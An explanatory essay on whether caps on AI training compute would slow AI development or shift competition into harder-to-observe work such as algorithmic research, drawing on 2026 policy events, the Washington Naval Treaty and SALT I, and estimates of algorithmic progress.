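# Do Compute Caps Push AI Competition Out of Sight?

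## What a compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A compute cap limits the computing power, or "compute", that AI developers may use. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. The most capable AI systems have needed more compute every year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the growth in training compute at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. People who want to slow AI development, or to keep the option of slowing it, therefore often propose limiting compute.

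Researchers disagree about the effects of a compute cap. Critics argue that a company barred from training a larger model will develop better methods and use more compute to run its existing models, that its rivals will pick up the gains, and that potential progress will build up until the cap ends. Defenders accept part of this but argue that a cap would still slow development on balance. A third group would limit the compute used for research as well as for training. Much of the disagreement is about which inputs make a model more capable and how much a given cap would limit them.

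### What goes into a more capable model

The best-known use of compute is the final training run. A company feeds a new model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until the model predicts the text well. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, the run may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). In post-training, which comes next, the company trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

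Long before the final training run, researchers use compute for experiments. They try new designs or data mixes on small models, drop the ideas that fail, and use the few that work in the next large run. This experiment compute is easy to forget because customers never see the small models, but much of the argument about caps concerns it.

Running a finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware than training it. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Developers can also get better answers through inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts.

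Two further inputs, algorithms and researchers, are not compute. Algorithms are the methods a company uses to train and run its models, and algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. AI models now do some of the research, though, so the distinction between researchers and compute is becoming less clear. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that models able to automate AI research could bring rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

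To put chips and methods on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × the gain from better algorithms

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later its researchers can reach the same capability with a third of the compute. Another run of 10^26 FLOP would then have three times the effective compute of the first, without any added chips. If the company also used four times as many operations, effective compute would rise twelvefold. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on the training run prevents the fourfold gain but leaves the threefold one. After two years at the same rates, effective compute would be 9 times its starting level with the cap and 144 times without it.

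The rates in the example are plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a trend of training runs for frontier language models growing four- to fivefold a year, though data on the leading companies' models have been thin since early 2025. The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett collects is threefold a year.

Either side can use this arithmetic. Over two years, the cap prevented a sixteenfold gain from compute but left a ninefold gain from better methods. The capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, so to keep models of that capability from appearing, a regulator would have had to lower the cap to one-ninth of its original level. The example also assumes that methods improve threefold a year with or without the cap, which both sides would dispute. If chips and research effort are substitutes,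 meaning they can replace each other, a company will shift effort into methods and the threefold rate will hold up or rise. If they are complements, meaning each is worth little without the other, the rate will fall, because researchers need large amounts of compute to find out which methods work.

### Why compute became the handle

Ansari, an engineer, gives three reasons why governments try to control compute before data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect compute, a state can deny access to it, and its quantity can serve as a rough measure of what a model will be able to do.

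Detection starts at the factory, because a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those plants depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett points out, so a hidden second supply is unlikely to appear soon. Once sold, most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, end up in relatively few large data centres.

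Those buildings use a great deal of electricity. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari cites, or an average of 150 kilowatts. At the end of 2025, the data centres that OpenAI rented had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. That is more than ten thousand times as much, though it served all of the company's work and BLOOM's figure covers one training run. From the 1.9 gigawatts, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Press reports of the company's cloud bill, about $16 billion for 2025, led to a broadly similar number. OpenAI had published its power capacity voluntarily, but the example still shows that outsiders can estimate a company's computing power from electricity and price figures.

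Electricity use is a much poorer guide to what the chips are doing. A power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that sorts workloads by their power and network use has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but only where the operators cooperated. Similarly, Epoch AI could estimate that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but it had to guess how much of that goes to their frontier models and how much to advertising, video recommendations and cloud customers.

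A method is even harder to observe, because it can fit on a few pages or in the memory of the people who worked it out. Barnett suggests that a government might police methods by keeping track of AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but this would fail if they moved to a country that refused to take part. Few people can push the frontier forward, which would help somewhat, since a state could hardly gather them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Finished models are no easier to track, because the weights of the leading freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on one portable disk.

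### Four places to put the limit

Limits on AI development are usually meant to achieve pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. A government could do this by limiting the operations in a training run, the chips a company has, the share of its compute that goes to research, or the measured performance of its models. Each limit leaves a different set of inputs unrestricted.

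A training-compute cap limits the number of operations that may go into training one model. It is the form of cap closest to existing law and the simplest to write down, but it also leaves companies the most freedom. A company may make as many runs below the ceiling as it likes, hire more researchers, buy more chips, and spend without limit on experiments and inference. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 illustrate the scale. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real use. On those assumptions, 1.7 million of them perform roughly 2 × 10^28 operations in a year. A training run at a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would use about half of one percent of that total, leaving the rest free for other work.

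A cap's effect would also depend on whether it counts post-training compute. The rule would have to address distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the smaller model's own count excludes the compute used to train the stronger one. Ansari lists distillation, later fine-tuning and splitting a run across several sites as ways around existing thresholds. Because of gaps like these, MIRI's proposal for an international agreement combines a training ceiling with restrictions on research.

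A cap on chips limits training, experiments and serving customers together, because all three draw on the same stock. It leaves the company free to divide that stock as it pleases and to improve its methods. A workable rule would have to count the chips a company uses rather than the chips it owns, so inspectors would have to follow rental contracts as well as deliveries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and says that about half of what it uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business. The nearest precedent is the American restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 on selling advanced chips to China. They limit which chips may leave the country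 but don't cap any one company's total, and as Ansari notes, they give officials no way to check who is using a chip after the sale.

A research-compute cap limits the share, or the amount, of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Experiments and training runs count against it, but serving customers does not. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, approach the same limit through minimum shares for outside customers and published safety work. A cap on the share leaves total compute free to grow. Ten percent of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 170,000. The company's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, and after one more such year the same ten percent would be 680,000. A cap on the amount would prevent that increase. Under either version, someone has to decide what counts as research. For example, when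 an engineer at an AI company has a model write code for the next training run, the chips are running inference for a research purpose.

The last option limits results instead of inputs, so that no model may score above a set level on agreed tests. Lifland and colleagues mention the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, as a possible measure, and would add private tests so that companies could not train for them. This is not strictly a compute cap, because chips, experiments, algorithms and staff all stay unrestricted, and a company could accumulate them while keeping its models just below the permitted level. Scores also depend on how much inference the tester allows for each question, so the same weights may stay under the limit with a little inference and exceed it with more. Testers can measure a model only after it exists, and Barnett argues that a company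 or state could then probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Limits on inputs can work earlier, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI company is publicly known to face a binding limit on its training runs, research compute or model capabilities. Governments have used compute thresholds to decide which companies must give them information. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer may still train a model with ten times as much compute. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above a threshold, until President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. Both systems relied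 on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Some of the pressure for stronger measures has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, but that none of them is in a position to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The letter does not mention compute and leaves open what the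 tools for pacing AI should be.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason in November, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

The White House took a different approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) summarises its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment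 of their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports.

None of the four layers concerns compute. The outside auditor judges whether a company's controls work as intended, and could do that without learning how many chips the company had used or for what. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

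On the day of the signing, Trump also promised that the government would not limit the development of AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in a television interview that day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI had halted the release of a new model the day before over safety concerns. Altman did not name a ceiling, and OpenAI remains free to change course.

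## The case that a cap drives competition into hidden work

Critics expect that if a government capped training runs and every company obeyed, the companies would go on competing just as hard, in work that officials can't easily observe. Their argument has five steps.

1. The prize for winning stays the same. The company with the best model still gets the customers and the investors, and governments still expect military and scientific advantages from leading in AI.
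2. Money and talent move to the inputs that the cap leaves free. A company that may not train a larger model can hire more researchers, run more experiments, extend post-training or spend more compute on each answer.
3. Those inputs are harder to see. A training run of 10^26 FLOP keeps 100,000 H100s busy for about a month, whereas a new method leaves little for an inspector to find.
4. The results spread. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals train on the outputs of released models. A method that needs less compute also suits groups that could never have afforded the original run.
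5. Progress builds up until the cap ends. Companies that by then know better methods, and own more chips, can combine the two in one very large run.

The critics' argument doesn't require all the money to move into hidden work. Suppose a company had set aside $5 billion for a training run that the cap now forbids. If its managers think spending the money on experiments would bring 80 percent as much progress, they will spend nearly all of it that way. If they think it would bring 10 percent, they may prefer to build capacity for customers. Some published evidence favours the critics. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that half of the innovations it catalogues would have been possible with only eight H100s, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware limits may still slow progress.

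A narrow limit might achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a six-week delay to pretraining, the first large training run on text, with all other research continuing. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer, and the number is a forecast rather than an observation of a real slowdown. It is still striking because Lifland wants much stricter limits than a training delay.

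### Which steps can fail

Critics conclude from these steps that a cap slows AI very little, makes development harder to watch, and makes the period after the cap more dangerous. A critic can give up one of these conclusions and still hold the others.

All three depend on a reward large enough to compete for and a useful way to spend the money elsewhere. A government could reduce the reward, and so the incentive to look for other routes, by also limiting which models companies may use or sell. If researchers could make little progress without larger training runs, spending the money elsewhere would achieve little, and companies would have almost nothing to hide, pass on or store up.

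Inspectors inside every company might see all of the research, but the models would keep improving unless the inspectors could also stop the work. Better inspection would therefore refute the claim that a cap pushes competition out of sight, but it wouldn't show that the cap slows AI progress.

Results can also fail to spread. A company that keeps its methods secret leaves its rivals where they were and may pull further ahead of them. This creates some tension in the critics' case, because a method hidden from inspectors will often stay hidden from competitors too. Critics can reasonably reply that competitors learn in ways that inspectors don't, for instance by hiring away the people who did the work, but an argument that assumes both near-perfect secrecy and rapid diffusion assumes too much.

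Companies will immediately use any method that helps at the permitted size, so only methods that pay off in larger runs will build up under the cap. The better companies adapt to the cap, the smaller the share of their gains that remains for its end. Investors may also leave. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, because investment depends on momentum and would be hard to restart. That would leave only the gradual improvement of chips. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, believing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But a long winter and a sudden burst of stored progress are very different outcomes, and opponents of a pause can't count both against it in full.

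### Belrose, Leicht and the forum authors

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, made an early version of the argument in September 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI. Proposals at the time, such as an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that March, would have stopped companies from training models more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose expected such a pause to leave safety researchers with only weak models to study, make a sudden jump in capability more likely, and push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

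Belrose argued that developers in a country with a pause could train models remotely on hardware in a country without one. The researchers who cared least about safety could work for foreign companies without leaving home, and foreign governments would encourage AI investment to get ahead while they could. Belrose also expected companies that stayed within the law to look for gaps in the definition of a "frontier" model, perhaps by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

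Most of these predictions assume that the pause would not be international. Belrose defended this assumption, arguing that every country gains by refusing to sign or by signing and cheating. A pause that covered all the major powers would close the foreign havens, but Belrose feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. The objection is therefore much weaker for readers who think international inspection is feasible and tolerable. The predictions remain untested, and Belrose expected some of them to be wrong.

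Events in 2026 give some support to the worry about foreign rivals. In September, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute the dismissal partly to China's fear of American containment, and Singer thinks China's position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Leicht warns that even if only one major American developer broke with the rest, almost as much risk would remain as before.

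Authors on LessWrong have focused on how a compute cap affects research. One of them, who would rather see governments nationalise AI development than pause it, argued that a cap pushes researchers to look for ways around it. The most valuable discoveries would be ways to split a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit, to combine earlier models, or to train with far less data and compute. Small companies, often with weaker security against theft, could then compete with large ones. The author was confident that huge gains were possible and would come quickly, but withheld the details for fear of helping someone find them, so readers cannot check this central claim.

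Another contributor imagined a workaround in which ten to a hundred specialised models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, would work together as one system. The contributor thought such a system might do nearly as well as a single larger model in settings such as factories, and every model in it would comply with the cap. A regulator could add up the compute of models that work together, but someone would then have to decide when two models count as one system.

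Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects mainly to stopping and restarting AI development. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders's office called "a reasonable pause". Leicht responded with the essay *Press Play To Continue*. According to the LessWrong post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the essay rests on the view that AI is being developed under better conditions than one could usually expect: few chips are idle, several companies compete at the frontier, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. On this view, a country that halts development gives up these conditions and may restart in worse ones. Later in the year, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) called this a "blunder".

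The post's author replied that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, and that comparing it to a fresh draw from a set of possible futures makes no sense. Leicht admitted that the essay had not developed the comparison well, and explained the reasoning behind it. A pause would frighten investors, the companies would take a heavy loss, and their owners would put some of the compute to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI is possible, so governments and other determined groups would look for new ways to build it, perhaps ones that a pause movement would not notice. These might need fewer chips from the multinational supply chain, and a state might lead the effort from the start.

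Leicht's version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on much stored progress. The danger is that other, less visible people take over the competition. The argument applies much more strongly to a complete halt than to a cap that lets companies keep selling their products, because such a cap would give investors less reason to leave. Leicht considers pacing, which allows for speeding up as well as slowing down, distinct from a pause and more promising, but objects that nobody has worked out how to do it. Leicht would probably not accept that every cap does more harm than good.

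There is no binding cap on AI to study, so critics turn to limits that governments have placed on other things, most recently American controls on chip exports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* says that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within a year of the tighter controls, and concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But the Mate 60 Pro is a phone, and the best factories elsewhere were already making 3-nanometre chips, so the example shows adaptation more than equal progress. A better example for AI is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* compares this with 30.84 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and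 adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The classic case of a limit that moved an arms race elsewhere is the treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. They had begun meeting there in November 1921 to prevent a race to build battleships. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, the cap was 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. It was 315,000 tons for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

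The Washington Naval Treaty gave aircraft carriers a separate allowance. It limited cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that protected trade and scouted for the fleet, to 10,000 tons each and guns of at most 8 inches in calibre. It did not limit how many cruisers a country could build, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

Navies then built cruisers up to the permitted size, according to StMU Research Scholars, a student research site at St. Mary's University in Texas. The first American examples, the two ships of the Pensacola class, displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. They could reach 32 knots, while no American battleship could exceed 21. Designers had to give something up to stay under the limit, and France's first two treaty cruisers had almost no armour, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Pen & Sword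 Books, in its description of its book *Warships After Washington*, says the treaty effectively stopped new battleships for a decade and put more emphasis on large cruisers.

Some navies also understated the weight of their ships. Tonnage is hard to define, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains, so the negotiators agreed to measure a ship fully equipped for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. Each government reported its own figures, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check them. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons. Britain suspected as much and had a chance to check in 1936, when one of them, the Gorizia, put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion and dockyard workers quietly measured it.

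The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set new limits, and navies adapted again. It restricted destroyers and submarines as well. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives allowances of 150,000 tons of destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 for Japan, with 52,700 tons of submarines for each country. The treaty also limited cruisers with 8-inch guns to eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. American and Japanese designers responded with cruisers of about the same size that carried fifteen guns of roughly 6 inches. Japan designed its Mogami class so that it could replace the guns later, and it fitted 8-inch guns in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system.

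All of this is good evidence that effort moves to whatever a limit doesn't cover, but weaker evidence that the effort becomes hidden. Anyone could watch a shipyard launch a cruiser, and rival navies had a good idea of how many cruisers the others had. They lacked a reliable figure for each ship's weight.

The treaty also achieved a good deal. The five powers had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, old and new, according to *CW2025 Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation from the naval wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy. A history from Kansas State University reports that the American plan stopped battle fleets at about half the level originally proposed by the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisers. Scrapping also met the politicians' goal of saving money, according to the U.S. Navy's own account. In Japan, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation,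 saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat, and moderates feared the cost of an arms race, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The cruisers replaced only part of what the navies gave up. At the opening of the conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap about 845,000 tons of capital ships. The London treaty later allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, about a fifth of that. Tonnage is only a rough guide to fighting power, but the gap is large. Before the conference, Britain had built the Hawkins class, cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons, and the negotiators chose the limit partly so that Britain could keep them. Without any treaty, navies would probably have built some large cruisers as well as battleships.

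It is hard to say how many battleships the treaty prevented. Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet the American admirals wanted, and Weapons and Warfare calls the race financially unsustainable, so some of the ships the treaty cancelled would never have been finished. On this view, the treaty prevented fewer battleships than the scrapping figures suggest, and less of the later cruiser building can have been a substitute for them.

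Carriers are a more awkward case for defenders of the treaty. The treaty let countries convert unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. Twenty years later, carriers had displaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific war. The treaty probably did not cause that change, since aircraft were improving anyway, but it did supply four large hulls to the navies that fought the war. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Countries then rushed to build new battleships, but they were also preparing for war, so the rush is poor evidence that progress had been stored up under the limits.

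### The SALT I agreement of 1972

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles by counting launchers, which each side could see. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States up to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviet Union up to 1,618 silos and 950 tubes.

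The two governments counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Regulators today favour limits on compute over limits on algorithms largely because compute is also easier to observe.

American engineers had by then developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three such warheads, entered service in 1970, and the Poseidon, a submarine missile that typically carried about ten, followed in 1971. The United States eventually deployed 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons. They replaced missiles that could each attack only one target, so the same number of launchers could now threaten about 6,600 targets instead of 1,046.

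The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with missiles that carried between four and ten warheads. The agreement barred either side from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the governments never agreed on how large a heavy missile was. This gap allowed the Soviet Union to replace many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads.

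The freeze is a close parallel for critics of caps, since the number of launchers, which inspectors could verify, stayed fixed while the number of warheads, which mattered in a war, multiplied. The timing weakens the parallel, though, because the United States had tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them two years before the freeze, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The agreement therefore cannot have prompted the American programme. It may have increased Soviet interest in MIRVs, because a country that can't add launchers can add warheads only to the missiles it already has, but Soviet designers were also working on MIRVs before 1972.

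The negotiators also passed up a chance to include MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban that required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing to continue, which would have let it catch up, and Washington refused. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The negotiators left MIRVs out partly for technical reasons and partly because the United States wanted to keep its advantage.

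The freeze did stop the growth in launchers. The Soviet Union had been adding them quickly and the United States had no plans to build more, so American officials argued that the alternative was a larger Soviet force. Without the agreement, there would probably have been more launchers, with just as many warheads on each. A second treaty, signed on the same day, limited missile defences to two sites for each country, which removed one of the main reasons for wanting more warheads. Both sides still deployed the new missiles, which they had already paid for.

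Anthropic has compared limits on AI with nuclear arms control but conceded that the comparison soon breaks down. In a passage quoted in a National University of Singapore commentary, the company wrote that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The commentary adds that arms control worked by managing the deployment of weapons, without trying to pause physics research. If so, a cap on training compute that leaves research free is closer to the nuclear precedent than a research ban would be, but it still has the weakness Anthropic identified, that training is easier to hide.

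Negotiators eventually extended both sets of limits to the things they had left out. The London treaty restricted the number of heavy cruisers eight years after Washington. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, limited missiles with multiple warheads. The START I treaty of 1991, nineteen years after SALT I, capped the warheads themselves and provided for inspectors to count them. An AI regulator would have to move much faster, because at threefold algorithmic progress a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6,500 in eight years.

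## The case that a cap still slows AI development

Defenders of compute caps can accept that companies would look for other ways to compete and still expect slower progress. A cap limits one of the two factors that make up effective compute, so companies could keep their old pace only by making up the whole loss with better methods. Defenders doubt that companies have enough unused research effort to do that.

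### Companies already want better methods

A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability is very valuable to an AI company whether or not a law limits its training runs, because the company can train the same model for half the money or a stronger one for the same money. Zach Stein-Perlman made this argument in 2023 in *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Stein-Perlman guesses that larger training runs and algorithmic progress "don't really trade off", and considers two ways a cap might speed up research on methods. A company could move staff from scaling up training to improving algorithms, but Stein-Perlman suspects that AI researchers don't switch so easily. It could also move money, but a lack of money probably wasn't what held the research back. If it was, the company had been making less algorithmic progress than it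 could have, and Stein-Perlman asks why it would do that.

Stein-Perlman presents these as guesses, but what companies have spent since then fits them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The companies also spend heavily on inputs that a training cap would not restrict. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI also uses coding agents to speed up its research, and measures how much they help in *Research acceleration* (2026). This spending suggests that the companies have little slack.

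A cap might also free less compute than critics suppose. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform roughly 2 × 10^28 operations a year. A cap that blocked a run of 10^27 FLOP would free about 5 percent of that capacity for other work. Blocking a run of 10^28 FLOP would free about half, so this argument weakens as the forbidden runs get larger.

People inside the companies do expect a cap to shift some effort elsewhere. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first large training run. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time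 to find better ways to train. Anthropic also publishes figures on how it divides its compute, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it says it expects those figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

OpenAI has already shifted compute toward post-training without any cap. It trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training was giving much better returns, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. So the claim that companies already pursue better methods as hard as they can is too strong. Defenders can instead argue that if companies already put their compute where they expect the best return, a cap can only push them toward something they had ranked lower. That would leave them worse off unless they had ranked their options badly. They may have done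 so, since a company may neglect a method that its rivals would soon copy, but critics would have to show that this happens on a large scale.

A cap would also interrupt some of the ways AI progress leads to more progress. Stein-Perlman writes that better models earn revenue that pays for more research, attract investors and talented staff, produce useful data, and help with the research itself. Companies also learn from large runs, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much better.

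### How much a freeze would remove

A cap's direct effect depends on two yearly growth rates. Let g_C be the factor by which compute in the largest training runs grows each year, and g_A the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. Effective compute grows by a factor of g_C × g_A a year. If a government freezes training runs at their present size, that factor falls to g_A.

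Researchers usually compare such rates in logarithms, because each multiplication of effective compute seems to add a roughly constant amount to a model's capability. On that scale the freeze removes this share of the growth:

share removed = ln g_C / (ln g_C + ln g_A)

With training compute growing fourfold a year, the results are as follows.

| Yearly algorithmic progress (g_A) | Share of growth removed | Time to make what would have been a year's progress | Algorithmic progress needed to hide the loss |
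|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 56% | 27 months | 12-fold a year |
| 10-fold | 38% | 19 months | 40-fold a year |
| 20-fold | 32% | 18 months | 80-fold a year |
| 60-fold | 25% | 16 months | 240-fold a year |

At threefold algorithmic progress, companies would have to improve their methods 12-fold a year to offset the freeze completely. On a logarithmic scale, their researchers would have to work about 2.3 times as fast, which defenders find implausible for companies that were already trying hard. The requirement at the bottom of the table is 240-fold, but it is easier to meet because research that already delivers 60-fold a year would only have to go about a third faster. Fast algorithmic progress therefore weakens the defenders' case in two ways, since compute matters less to begin with and researchers need a smaller speed-up to replace it.

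These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that everyone obeys the cap, that it counts all the compute that goes into a model, and that methods improve as fast with the freeze as without it. Defenders of a cap think the last assumption understates the slowdown, because researchers need compute to find better methods. The figures also assume a cap at the size of today's largest run. If runs grow fourfold a year, a cap ten times higher would have no direct effect for about 20 months.

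### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, but the lowest and highest measure different things. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. The study compared 231 language models by how much compute each used and how well it predicted text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains companies have since made with reinforcement learning.

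The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and traced how the smallest training compute of any model that had reached each score fell over time. The weighted average of these trends was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold. The individual trends ran from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. One reader took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that the result was due to two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher left both out, the average fell to 44-fold and the median didn't change. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

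Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Most earlier work tried to measure progress at the frontier, or how much the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers know the capability is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute that trained BERT itself. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the same compute.

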